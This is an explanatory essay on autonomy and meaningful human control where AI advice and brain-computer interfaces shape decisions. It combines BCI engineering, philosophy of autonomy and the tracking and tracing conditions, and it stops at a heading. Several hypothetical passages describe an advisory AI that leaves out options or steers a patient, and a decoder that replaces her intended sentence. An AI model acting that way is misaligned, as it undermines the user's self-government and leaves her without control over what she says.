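# Human autonomy and control when AI advises decisions and connects to the brain

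## How do AI advice and brain interfaces enter a person's decisions?

Human autonomy is a person's ability to run their life by their own values and reasons. Two technologies now affect how people exercise it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems advise people on what to buy, whom to hire and which treatment to accept. Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) are devices that read brain activity to control a computer or machine, and in some cases stimulate the brain. They let some paralysed people speak, type and move again. Modern BCIs also use AI to work out what the user is trying to say or do.

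AI advice and brain interfaces are both meant to help people do what they want, and for many users they succeed. The way they help, however, raises concerns about autonomy. A system that fills in missing words makes speech much faster, but it sometimes fills in the wrong words. Good advice can improve a patient's choice or, in effect, replace it. The practical question is when a decision influenced by a machine is still the person's own, and what would keep it that way.

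### Three routes into a decision

A machine can advise the person, complete or carry out what the person began, or change the brain state from which the decision comes.

AI advice is more familiar than brain interfaces. Someone asks a chatbot whether to take a job or stay on a drug, and it gives a recommendation with reasons. She reads the answer on a screen and can weigh, doubt or ignore it. The answer can still steer her, for instance by leaving out options, but it can only have an effect through her judgement.

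In completion, a system finishes something the person is already doing. For example, a phone keyboard turns "see you tomo" into "see you tomorrow". Completion matters more when a brain-computer interface (BCI) turns a noisy brain signal into a sentence, because the user may have no other way to speak. She exercises judgement before she starts, and again afterwards if she sees the result before it takes effect.

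A brain stimulator passes current into the brain and alters movement, alertness or mood without first making a recommendation that the person could reject. She may notice that she feels better but not that she now weighs risks differently. Coffee and antidepressants raise a milder version of the same issue, though neither adjusts its own dose from moment to moment, as some stimulators do.

These routes can overlap. A keyboard that offers three possible next words is both giving advice about a sentence and completing it. The distinction is still useful because a remedy for one route may do nothing for another. A notice that an answer may be wrong can help someone weigh advice, but it doesn't help against a change in mood.

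### Autonomy, agency and control

People who write about brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) tend to treat several different concepts as the same. The UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*, which covers British users of an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company, includes a statement that using technology is "a vital aspect of personal agency" and that the implant could "return autonomy". Agency and autonomy are different, and everyday cases show that a person can have one without the other.

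*Autonomy* means governing oneself by values and reasons that are one's own, with the competence to act on them. Take a smoker who has sincerely resolved to quit and walks to the shop for cigarettes anyway. He plans the trip and carries it out perfectly well, so his capacity to act is fine. What has failed is government by the values he stands behind. (What makes a value someone's own is a matter of long dispute among philosophers.)

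*Agency* is the capacity to form intentions and carry them out. A woman whose mouth is numb from a dental injection knows what she wants to tell the receptionist but cannot form the words. She has lost agency over her speech for an hour, though her autonomy is intact, and she writes a note instead.

The *sense of agency* is the feeling of having caused an action, which can be present or absent whether or not the person caused it. For example, a passenger in a lift presses a "close doors" button that isn't connected. The doors close on their timer, and she feels that she closed them.

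*Control* is the ability to bring about the outcome one intends, and to change or stop it. A driver using cruise control still controls the car's speed, as long as touching the brake turns cruise control off. If the driver turns the wheel on black ice and the car slides straight on, the driver has a clear intention but no control over the car's direction. *Meaningful human control* is a stricter standard. It requires enough control that a system responds to human reasons and some human can rightly bear responsibility for what it does.

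A BCI can therefore restore one of these and leave another in doubt. For example, a woman who can speak again has regained agency but may still have imperfect control over which words come out.

### From electrodes to words

The best-documented example is a speech BCI that Casey Harrell uses at home. Harrell has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells behind voluntary movement, and listeners can barely understand his natural speech. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe how the system works. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in his speech motor cortex, the strip of brain that drives the muscles of speech. When he tries to talk, the following happens:

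1. The electrodes record voltages from nearby neurons. For each of the 256 electrodes, a computer counts the electrical spikes and measures the signal's power, which gives 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.
2. A *decoder*, the program that turns recorded brain activity into an estimate of what the user is trying to do or say, converts these numbers into probabilities. It covers the 39 speech sounds of American English, plus silence and a technical blank, and updates every 80 milliseconds.
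3. Language models combine those probabilities with a *language prior*, an estimate of which words are likely, and search a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for the most probable sequence.
4. The words appear on a screen as he goes. At the end of the sentence a synthetic voice, which the team trained to match his voice before the illness, can read them aloud.

The language prior strongly affects the output. If the sounds alone leave "cat" and "cap" about equally likely, the surrounding words usually determine which one is chosen. As a result, mistakes can come out as fluent English. Harrell marked the output "we were to understand or figure out in that moment" as flatly incorrect, but a visitor would have no particular reason to doubt it.

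When researchers asked Harrell to repeat sentences from a screen, the newest decoder got 99.2% of words right. In his everyday use, the system got 53.3% of 183,060 sentences entirely right. He corrected another 12.9% and rated 26.1% mostly correct, which leaves about 8% wrong. The 53.3% probably understates the system's accuracy, because he rated strictly (a missing plural counted as an error) and often ran several sentences together. Only Harrell knows what he meant, so his ratings are the only measure of everyday accuracy, and better engineering won't change that.

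He can fix errors by looking at on-screen buttons, and a privacy mode stops the recording. Card and colleagues made the buttons attract the gaze cursor when it comes close, which reduces mis-selections. This is a small example of *shared control*, in which the user's command and the machine's command jointly produce the action.

The same chain of electrodes, decoder and output also works for movement. Two participants in BrainGate, the research programme that also includes Harrell, typed on a standard keyboard layout by attempting finger movements, according to Mass General Brigham's *brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people*. A clinicians' update, *Brain-computer interface*, describes a man with a spinal cord injury who fed himself when decoded signals drove electrodes in his arm muscles. Another patient, who had a stimulator over the spinal cord, walked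 on stairs and steep ramps with crutches.

### Reading and stimulating

Harrell's implant only reads brain activity. Other devices write to the brain by delivering electrical current, and some do both. *New Tech Offers Glimpse Into Future of BCIs* (Isaacs-Thomas, 2025) shows a man operating a robotic arm while electrical stimulation of his brain lets him feel sensations from the robot's hand as if they came from his own.

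Deep brain stimulation, which treats the tremor of Parkinson's disease and other conditions, has been in medical use for decades. Conventionally, the settings stay fixed until a clinician changes them. In *closed-loop stimulation*, the device adjusts the stimulation itself in response to the brain activity it measures. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on the website of MIT's computing college, describes the usual method for Parkinson's. The device monitors a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles per second in the subthalamic nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. A controller learns how much stimulation to give each patient for each level of the rhythm, then changes the voltage or frequency in real time.

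The evidence is thinner for depression. The essay ranks closed-loop treatment as promising, while noting that adaptive stimulation already acts on mood-related circuits. According to the essay, fatigue, a change of medication or an ageing electrode can make the signals differ from those the model was trained on, and the model may then assign high confidence to the wrong reading. Such an error is harder to notice with a mood stimulator than with a speech decoder, because the patient has only her own mood to go by, rather than a strange sentence on a screen.

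According to the essay, speech BCIs can't reach private thought because they record from motor areas, where the brain is already trying to produce output. They roughly restore a broken connection between intention and speech. This reassurance holds for attempted speech, but it looks less secure since researchers began to decode "inner speech", words a person thinks without trying to say them. A Bloomberg explainer carried by NDTV in May 2026 lists this decoding among recent breakthroughs.

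### Inside the skull or outside it

Electrodes can sit inside the cortex, on its surface, in a blood vessel, outside the dura (the brain's protective membrane) or on the scalp. Electrodes closer to the neurons generally give a cleaner signal but require riskier surgery.

Scalp devices mostly use electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical potentials through the skull. Edelman, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, explain that bone degrades the signal enough to limit performance, although the method is cheap and safe enough for studies with thousands of people. A typical EEG speller shows a grid of letters and flashes its rows and columns in random order. The brain produces a recognisable response to a rare event it has been waiting for, so the computer finds the row and the column that triggered one and types the letter where they cross. The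 user picks from a menu that somebody else drew up, which hardly matters when the menu is the alphabet but would matter more if it held ready-made answers.

### What exists in late 2026

Very few people have an implanted brain-computer interface (BCI), and estimates vary with the criteria used. According to *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, a review of long-term trials from 1998 to 2023 found 67 participants, while another review with broader criteria found 214 patients. In *Brain-computer interface trials are taking off* (2026), the researcher Mariska Vansteensel puts the current figure at "around 150 people". The tracker BCI Intel's *BCI Implant Count* (2026) counts more than 200,000 by including deep brain stimulators and similar commercial implants. The tracker is a weak source for a precise number, but the gap in scale is believable, because far more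 people live with a device that stimulates the brain than with one that decodes speech or movement.

China's regulator approved the first implantable brain-computer interface (BCI) for medical use in March 2026. People's Daily's *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use* describes the device, called NEO, as a coin-sized implant that sits outside the dura and lets people with spinal cord injuries grasp objects through an air-powered glove. IBTimes UK's *China Beats Elon Musk* reports that it has eight electrodes and went through trials with 36 participants. In July, a patient in Shanghai became the first person to receive a commercially approved BCI implant, according to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026). American devices are at an earlier stage. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer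 Chips in Human Brain*, reports Neuralink's announcement that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let it begin a pivotal trial, which could support a later application to sell its implant. The implant remains investigational.

| Device | Where the electrodes sit | People, by latest count | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | In the cortex | 30+ | US pivotal trial approved | Silverman |
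| Blackrock Utah Array | In the cortex | 55+ | About two decades of human testing | NDTV |
| Precision Neuroscience | On the brain's surface | 85+ | US clearance for under 30 days' use | NDTV |
| Synchron | In a blood vessel | 10 | Clinical testing | NDTV |
| Neuracle NEO | Outside the dura | 36 in trials | On sale in China | IBTimes UK |

These rows add up to a little over 200, or about 130 without Precision's implants, which have mostly been temporary. Much of the disagreement between published counts may therefore be due to whether they include short-term recordings.

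Claims that implants restore independence are based on limited measurement. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a systematic review of 112 studies, found that 69.6% reported how well the decoder worked, but only 17.9% assessed clinical outcomes. Harrell's testimony is strong evidence, but only for one man. ScienceAlert's *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice* quotes him telling the researchers that the device lets him "stay tethered to my life as a human being".

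Several much-discussed abilities remain plans. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists device control and speech as active and restored vision as "upcoming". Neuralink wants to implant 20,000 people a year by 2031, according to Bloomberg, and other companies hope to sell ultrasound devices to healthy consumers. *The Merge*, Vance's profile of Neuralink's first patient, presents him as an early step towards a fusion of human and artificial intelligence. The implant let him move a cursor by thinking. None of the devices in the table reads a considered decision from the brain, such as whether to continue a treatment.

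### An invented patient

A hypothetical patient, Ruth, illustrates the three routes. She has ALS and cannot speak. An implanted BCI like Harrell's decodes her attempted speech, but its language model also finishes sentences she has begun. A second implant gives her closed-loop stimulation for depression. Her doctor has asked whether she wants to continue a drug that may slow the disease but makes her sick for several days each month. Before she answers, she consults an AI system.

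Ruth's decision could stop being her own before the conversation starts. Suppose that in the morning the stimulator detects a pattern associated with low mood and raises the current. By noon she feels able to carry on with the drug, though last week she wanted to stop. The device may have changed her mind for her, or it may have restored judgement that the depression was distorting, and we can't tell which from the recording of her brain activity.

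When an AI system lays out a person's options, it may leave out the one she would have liked best, such as a lower dose. It may also argue so fluently that she adopts its conclusion without checking it against what she cares about. She can refuse the advice at any point, but she may not do so.

The last risk comes when Ruth speaks. She means to say "I want to stop if the sickness gets worse", but after four words the language model finishes the sentence as "I want to stop the treatment", and a voice like her own reads it out. She could correct it, but that takes effort, she is tired, and the doctor is already nodding. If she lets the sentence stand, she might later be unsure whether she chose those words, and it isn't clear who should be responsible for the result.

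Removing the machines would not make Ruth's decision more her own, because untreated depression also distorts judgement and a relative interpreting slurred speech also has to guess at words. Harrell communicated at 6.8 words per minute through expert interpreters before his implant, and he averages 56 with it.

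## What makes a decision a person's own?

Outside influences shape every decision. Ruth's parents, her doctors and her illness shaped what she wants long before any machine did. A theory of autonomy therefore has to distinguish influences that merely contribute to a person's self-government from those that undermine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) reports wide agreement that brainwashing and addiction clearly threaten autonomy, but no agreement about why they do.

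In a minimal sense, Ruth makes her own decision even if she does exactly what an adviser tells her, because she must first judge that she should follow the advice, and nobody else can make that judgement for her. But a person can have authority over a decision without having power over it. If the army dictates which laws a president must approve, the president still signs them. The accounts that follow differ over what a person needs, besides authority, to govern their own decisions.

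### Endorsement: does she want to be moved by this desire?

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that whether a decision is a person's own depends on her attitude to her desires. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A *second-order desire* is a desire about a desire, such as wanting to be rid of the craving to smoke. Frankfurt's account depends on a narrower kind, the *second-order volition*, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A doctor who treats addicts has a second-order desire but no second-order volition if he wants to feel their craving, in order to understand it, without wanting it to make him take the drug.

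Frankfurt imagines three addicts who all take the drug. The unwilling addict wants not to act on his craving but does so anyway. The willing addict is glad to have his craving. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which desire he acts on. *Frankfurt's Theory*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, quotes Frankfurt's definition of a wanton as someone who "does not care about his will". Course notes from Pomona College quote his statement that a person exercises free will by "securing the conformity of his will to his second-order volitions". On this view, a decision is a person's own if the person wants to be moved by the desire that led to it.

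Gerald Dworkin developed a similar view, in which autonomy is the capacity to reflect on one's desires and accept or change them. He added that manipulation and deception must not control this reflection.

Endorsement is an undemanding test, since the willing addict passes it even though he couldn't stop if he tried. Scanlon notes that Frankfurt thinks this addict acts freely and is responsible but lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that his craving is one he wants to act on. Still, if we apply the test to implants, a patient's action could count as her own even if a device held the wish behind it in place.

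The best-known objection to Frankfurt's account is that it leads to a regress. A second-order volition is only another desire. If Ruth's wish to stop her drug needs the approval of a higher wish before it counts as hers, the higher wish seems to need approval too, and so on without end. Frankfurt first answered that a person can end the series by a "decisive commitment" to one desire. The philosopher Gary Watson called this arbitrary. Frankfurt later conceded that his account had been "terribly obscure", as Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*.

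Frankfurt next compared commitment to checking a sum, an answer also covered in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Someone who has added up a column twice and got the same total can reasonably stop, because she expects every further check to agree. Frankfurt later appealed to "satisfaction", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as an absence of "restlessness or resistance" towards the motive. This ends the series, since being at ease with a desire isn't another desire. But satisfaction seems a poor way to detect interference, because anything that calms a person also makes her more satisfied.

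Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, drops the levels and distinguishes desiring from valuing by where the motivation comes from. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet while seeing no value in doing it. For Watson, an action is unfree when the person's own motives keep her from what she most values. Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *In Defense of the Platonic Model*, defends this view against several charges, including the regress.

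This view still doesn't easily explain cases where people act against their own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who concludes that she has overriding reason to give up her child for adoption, but cannot recognise herself in doing it. If she keeps the child, it would be odd to say that the decision wasn't hers.

### History: how did the desire get there?

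All these versions depend on the person's state of mind when she acts. Alfred Mele uses the story of Ann and Beth to argue that this isn't enough. Ann is a philosopher who works very long hours because she came to value doing so over many years. Beth is equally gifted but prefers a fuller life. Their dean hires brainwashers who give Beth a copy of Ann's values overnight, without her knowledge. Beth then examines her new values and endorses them wholeheartedly. Her attitudes now match Ann's, so a test based only on present attitudes must give the same result for both women. Mele concludes that only Ann is living by her own values.

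He explains that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her mental life and left her with values she can't shed. He makes an exception for people who arrange such a change themselves, as a smoker might by taking a pill that removes the craving.

John Christman bases the historical requirement on the person's own reaction. A desire is hers if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to the process. Her reflection must be free of self-deception and of anything that disables reflection, such as drugs or hypnosis. Someone who learns of a secret manipulation and does not object might meet Christman's requirement but not Mele's.

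One objection to historical accounts is that they are circular. To separate acceptable influences from unacceptable ones, we seem to need to know already which processes leave a person governing herself, which is what the account was supposed to explain. Mele's notion of bypassing partly answers this objection. Whether an influence worked through someone's ability to assess and revise her values or bypassed it is a psychological question, and we can often answer it without settling what autonomy is. Childhood remains a difficult case because a small child has few such abilities for her parents to bypass.

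A more radical objection is that Ann's values have outside causes too. Derk Pereboom supports it with four cases in which a man commits murder. In the first, neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they only programme him at the start of his life. In the third, a strict community trains him instead. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier events determine everything that happens. Pereboom can find no relevant difference between each case and the next, so he concludes that if the man isn't responsible in the first case, he isn't responsible in the last.

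Some defenders of ordinary responsibility try to distinguish manipulation from ordinary causes, usually by separating causes that work through a person's reasoning from causes that bypass it. Others accept that a manipulated man with all the normal capacities would be responsible. Removing the causes doesn't obviously help either, because if nothing earlier determined Ruth's attitude to her drug, it is hard to see how *she* determined it. Pereboom may be right about ultimate responsibility, but his argument doesn't help us decide which machines to worry about, because if outside causes are enough to take a decision away from Ruth, she had already lost it before anyone implanted anything.

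### Reasons: would she have responded to a different situation?

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza start from the process that produced the action, which they call the *mechanism*. A thought experiment adapted from Frankfurt shows why. Someone secretly puts a device in a voter's brain that will make her choose candidate A, but only if she is about to choose someone else. She chooses A by herself, so the device never intervenes. She could not have chosen otherwise, but the vote still seems to be hers because her ordinary deliberation produced it. Fischer and Ravizza therefore hold the actual mechanism fixed and ask what it would have done if the reasons had been different.

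They require the mechanism to recognise reasons in a pattern that an outsider can make sense of. A patient who would stop taking a drug if it caused two days of sickness a month, but would keep taking it if it caused ten, shows no such pattern. They also require the mechanism to be able to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation.

The person must also have made the mechanism her own. On their account she does this by coming to see herself as someone whose choices have effects in the world, and as a fair target for praise and blame when she acts from that mechanism. This view of herself has to rest on her evidence. Most people acquire it for ordinary deliberation as they grow up. Secret manipulation of the brain is a different mechanism, and its victim has not taken responsibility for it. A patient who has lived with a stimulator for years and knows what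 it does might be in a better position than the victim, although Fischer and Ravizza did not build their theory for her. (The same concern with reasons underlies the "tracking" condition for human control of machines.)

Skilled enough manipulators could install all of this, including the responsiveness to reasons and the person's belief that they are responsible. Fischer and Ravizza reply that an installed belief would not be based on the evidence in the appropriate way. This seems right, but it makes their account depend partly on the person's history, and they do not fully define "appropriate".

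The opposite objection is that the requirement is too strict. Suppose jealousy had left Othello unable to take in any evidence of his wife's innocence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that he would still be the author of her murder. A defender of the requirement can answer that Othello might have held back for another reason, such as a witness in the room, and that this much responsiveness is enough for responsibility. If so, a decision can be a person's own even if it is very badly informed, which matters for anyone who takes incomplete advice from a machine.

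### Relationships: does she trust her own judgement?

A person can pass every test described so far and still think her own judgement worthless. Paul Benson describes a woman whose husband, a doctor, sincerely diagnoses her as mad, in line with the medicine of his day. She believes him. She can still reason and she endorses what she does, but she no longer thinks she is competent to answer for it. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected accounts that respond to such cases in a 2000 volume, under the name *relational autonomy*. On these accounts, governing oneself requires self-respect and self-trust, and other people can supply or destroy both. Depression can also destroy them, even when other people do nothing to undermine them.

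Some theorists also restrict what an autonomous person can value. Reath's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998) describes accounts in which values that clearly harm a person's own fulfilment may indicate a lack of autonomy. Stoljar has made a related argument about women who act on oppressive norms they have absorbed.

The danger is paternalism. A doctor who can say that a patient's values aren't really hers has an excuse to overrule her, and the patients he overrules will often be the ones whom others already ignore. Requiring only self-trust, whatever the person values, removes much of this danger. If Ruth has lost confidence in her judgement, the account doesn't entitle anyone else to decide for her. The natural response is to help her regain that confidence by giving her more time or a better listener.

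### Could the machine be part of the person?

The accounts so far treat the machine as an outside influence. Clark and Chalmers (1998) question that boundary in *The extended mind*, arguing that a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head should also count as thinking when it happens elsewhere. Players of the computer game Tetris, for example, can rotate a falling shape in their minds, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button. They use the button partly to find out whether the shape fits, so on this view pressing it is part of their thinking.

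Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He hears of an exhibition, looks up the museum's address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind, and Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same of Otto. They list the features that make his notebook count as part of his memory:

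1. He consults it constantly, and rarely acts without it where it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is there because he did.

They regard the fourth as arguable, because people might acquire ordinary beliefs through subliminal perception or tampering with memory.

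José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold applied the idea to artificial intelligence in 2019. They call a system an *AI extender* when it is so closely coupled to a person's thinking that taking it away removes the benefit or leaves the person worse off than before they had it. A word predictor that a paralysed person uses all day is a good candidate, unlike a chatbot that someone consults once about a drug.

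The fourth condition matters more for AI than it did for Otto, who wrote his own entries, because a language model produces sentences its user has never seen. Clark and Chalmers say that an imagined twin of Otto whose notebook gives the wrong street believes the wrong address. If we drop the fourth condition and apply the same reasoning to an AI extender, a company could update the model and change what its users believe while they sleep. Clark and Chalmers give no general answer about a tampered notebook, but they suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with her person.

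### Automatic trust and the ability to question

The third condition also seems bad for autonomy. Otto automatically endorses what is in his notebook, but almost every account of ownership gives some role to the ability to step back and question. The more a tool becomes part of someone's mind, the less she seems to govern what it contributes.

Ordinary memory suggests that the conflict is smaller than this. Inga doesn't check her memory either, but when a name feels wrong or two recollections clash, she stops and thinks. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes skilled tool use the same way. A carpenter attends to the wood until something goes wrong, and then she examines the hammer. Her skill lies in knowing when to shift her attention. So automatic trust is compatible with autonomy as long as something reliably interrupts it when something seems wrong.

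AI systems often fail without any sign that would interrupt the user's trust. A damaged shovel looks and feels damaged, and radiologists learn to spot when a patient has moved during a scan. A language model's fluent mistakes carry no such sign, and Buijsman and colleagues point out that an AI system's stated confidence is an unreliable guide. The user then trusts the tool as Inga trusts her memory, but without the occasional doubt that makes her trust reasonable. The tension is therefore real for tools whose failures don't show, and better failure signals would reduce it.

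Even if a machine were a perfect extender, and so part of Ruth's mind, that would not settle who owns the decision or any of the earlier questions. The unwilling addict's craving is inside his head and certainly part of his mind, but Frankfurt still denies that it is the will he wants.

### Ruth under each test

The tests apply to Ruth's new wish to continue the drug she wanted to stop last week, to the chatbot's advice that left out the option of a lower dose, and to the finished sentence that is missing its "if".

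| Test | New wish after stimulation | Conclusion taken from the chatbot | Sentence the model finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Hers, if she wants it to move her | Hers, if she stands behind it | Not hers, unless she approves it |
| History | Hers, if she would accept how it arose | Doubtful, if she would object to the omission | Not hers, since her reasoning did not produce the ending |
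| Reasons | Hers, if worse sickness would still change her mind | Hers, if she weighed the arguments | Not hers, since word probabilities chose the ending |
| Relationships | More hers, if it restores her self-trust | Less hers, if she now defers by habit | Depends on whether the doctor lets her correct it |
| Extended mind | Doesn't settle ownership | Chatbot probably not part of her mind | Decoder perhaps part of her, but she never endorsed the ending |

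The accounts disagree most about Ruth's new wish. She may say sincerely that she is glad to feel this way, which on Frankfurt's account counts strongly toward the wish being her own. But the current that produced the wish may also have produced the gladness, so her answer is weak evidence. Mele's exception for changes that people arrange themselves seems to apply, since she chose the implant, but it is less clear that she arranged this change. She agreed to have her depression treated, and perhaps never considered that this might change her mind about a drug for a different disease.

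Her doctor can learn more by varying the reasons. He could ask what she would do if the sickness lasted twice as long, or if the drug worked half as well. If she cheerfully says yes to everything, her mood is probably making the decision. Last week's refusal deserves the same questions, because a depressed patient who would refuse under any conditions isn't responding to reasons either. (Patients with real stimulators complicate this picture further.)

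Much depends on what Ruth did with the chatbot's answer. If she weighed the arguments, and would have chosen the lower dose if she had known about it, she meets Fischer and Ravizza's requirements even though she was badly informed. She may not meet Christman's, since she might well object if she learned how the answer steered her. If she would have followed the opposite advice just as readily, her deliberation contributed little beyond the decision to obey.

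The finished sentence is the clearest case, except on the view that satisfaction is only the absence of resistance. Ruth is tired and lets the sentence stand, so on that view her exhaustion could pass for approval. This is a good reason not to infer consent from silence. Her wish hasn't changed, but she has lost control over what her doctor hears.

In *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Richter (2026) accepts that a device can take over the means to a patient's goal, as a speech decoder does when it helps her produce words. He sees a problem when the device sets or changes goals in ways she can't understand, challenge or interrupt. Choosing between "cat" and "cap" stays well within this limit. Dropping the "if" from Ruth's sentence replaces her instruction with a different one, so the model goes too far unless she has a practical way to stop it before the doctor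 acts.

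## What makes human control of a machine meaningful?

A stop button would help Ruth only if she noticed the missing "if", understood what the decoder had done and had time to press it before her doctor acted. Campaigners and diplomats faced the same problem with weapons, and they use the term *meaningful human control* for the kind of control that a button alone doesn't provide.

### The "fire" button

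An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. The person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 while calling on the UK government to regulate such weapons (Wood, 2026). He wanted humans to control each individual attack.

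Roff, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper that she wrote with Moyes for delegates to UN talks, starts from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a person who presses "fire" because a computer tells them to, without understanding the situation, has no control in any substantive sense. The paper then lists what improves control:

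- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the goal, the technology and the setting
- a chance to act and intervene in time
- people who will have to answer for the result

The list doesn't specify how much of each is enough. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that "meaningful" is meant to mark a gap that policymakers have to fill.

States haven't agreed on what makes human control meaningful. They accept that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force, but the consensus stops there, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* reports that several influential countries, above all the United States, fear the scrutiny that the idea of meaningful human control could invite. The UN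 expert group now writes of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which Wood regards as more a change of label than of substance. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a conference in Geneva in November 2026 gave the group two years to develop an international instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapt Fischer and Ravizza's theory that an action is a person's own if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that the person has made her own. They treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and turn each of these two requirements into a condition on the machine.

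*Tracking* is the condition that a system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and facts. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, which requires that your belief would have changed if the facts had been different. Suppose you turn on the television and see Federer win the Wimbledon final. He has just won, but the broadcaster is showing last year's match, which he also won. Your belief that he won this year is true, but you would have held it even if he had lost, so you don't know that he won.

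Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same standard to machines in two ways. A weapon system would have to register any children at the target, and its behaviour would have to change if the commander's reasons changed. Good results don't prove that a system meets this standard. One program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and appeared to do it perfectly, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

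Tracking also depends on what the users know. A fuel gauge that always reads 10% too high tracks the fuel for a crew who know about the error, but not for a crew who don't.

*Tracing* is the condition that a system's actions lead back to at least one human who is in a position to understand what the system can do and that other people may rightly blame them for its effects. The condition is modeled on the case of a drunk driver, who can't control the car at the moment of the crash but whom we hold responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. With a machine, the earlier choice may be a designer's or a commander's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want such a person to exist before anything goes wrong, because someone who understands both the machine and their own responsibility can prevent harm and has a motive to do so.

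A system can satisfy either condition without the other. Suppose a weapon reliably tells tanks from tractors on the terrain where an army uses it, and holds fire as soon as the commander's orders change. Within those limits, it meets the tracking condition. Its programmers know exactly what it can and can't do, but they assume the commander is responsible for using it properly. The commander accepts that responsibility but, for lack of training, believes the weapon can do far more than it can. The weapon therefore fails the tracing condition even when it works correctly, because nobody understands both its abilities and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this split between programmers and commanders as a responsibility gap.

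Suppose a farmer builds the wolf detector into a gate to protect her sheep. She knows that it responds to snow and accepts the blame for whatever it lets through, so the gate's actions easily trace back to her. But the gate fails tracking because it will open for a wolf in summer, and accepting the blame does not protect her sheep.

Neither condition requires the reasons to be good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, which is part of why she is guilty. The reasons also don't have to be the user's. A system can track those of designers or legislators instead, which makes sense for a car that should obey traffic law rather than an impatient driver.

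This is less reassuring for an implant. Ruth's decoder could be under meaningful human control without being under Ruth's control if it followed its manufacturer's policy about what it may say, and the manufacturer understood the device and accepted responsibility for it. The designers of a device that speaks for someone have to specify that the relevant reasons are that person's.

### What an engineer would check

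*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns the two conditions into four properties that a design team can work on. One of its examples is a hiring system that scores video interviews using the applicants' words, facial expressions and tone of voice. The employer sets a pass mark, and neither the employer nor the applicants learn how the system arrived at a score.

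1. The system has explicit moral limits and stays within them. Engineers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated car may drive. They would add what the system ought not to do, after asking the people it affects, and then check that something in the design enforces the limits. In hiring, the employer may want less discrimination, while applicants want a say in how they present themselves.
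2. People and machine have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities. An engineer would test whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether its assumptions about them are true. If the model's idea of "teamwork" differs from the employer's, the scores will mislead even when the software works as its makers intended.
3. People have the ability and authority that their responsibility requires. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. The engineer would check that the person in charge has the time, information and skill to intervene. A manager who signs off the system's shortlist without assessing anyone has the authority to hire but has lost much of the ability to choose.
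4. The system's actions link to decisions by people who know they are responsible. This has to work in both directions. Whoever sets the pass mark should realise at the time that it will decide people's prospects, and an investigator who starts from one rejected applicant should be able to find out who set it and why. The engineer can pick a past case and try.

The third property is hard to achieve in brain interfaces. A "delete" button that Ruth selects with her eyes gives her authority over a sentence, but she lacks the ability to use that authority if she is tired and the voice starts speaking before she can select the button.

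Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary, but a system could have them all and still not be fully under human control. Each comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the case.

### Does the term mean too many things?

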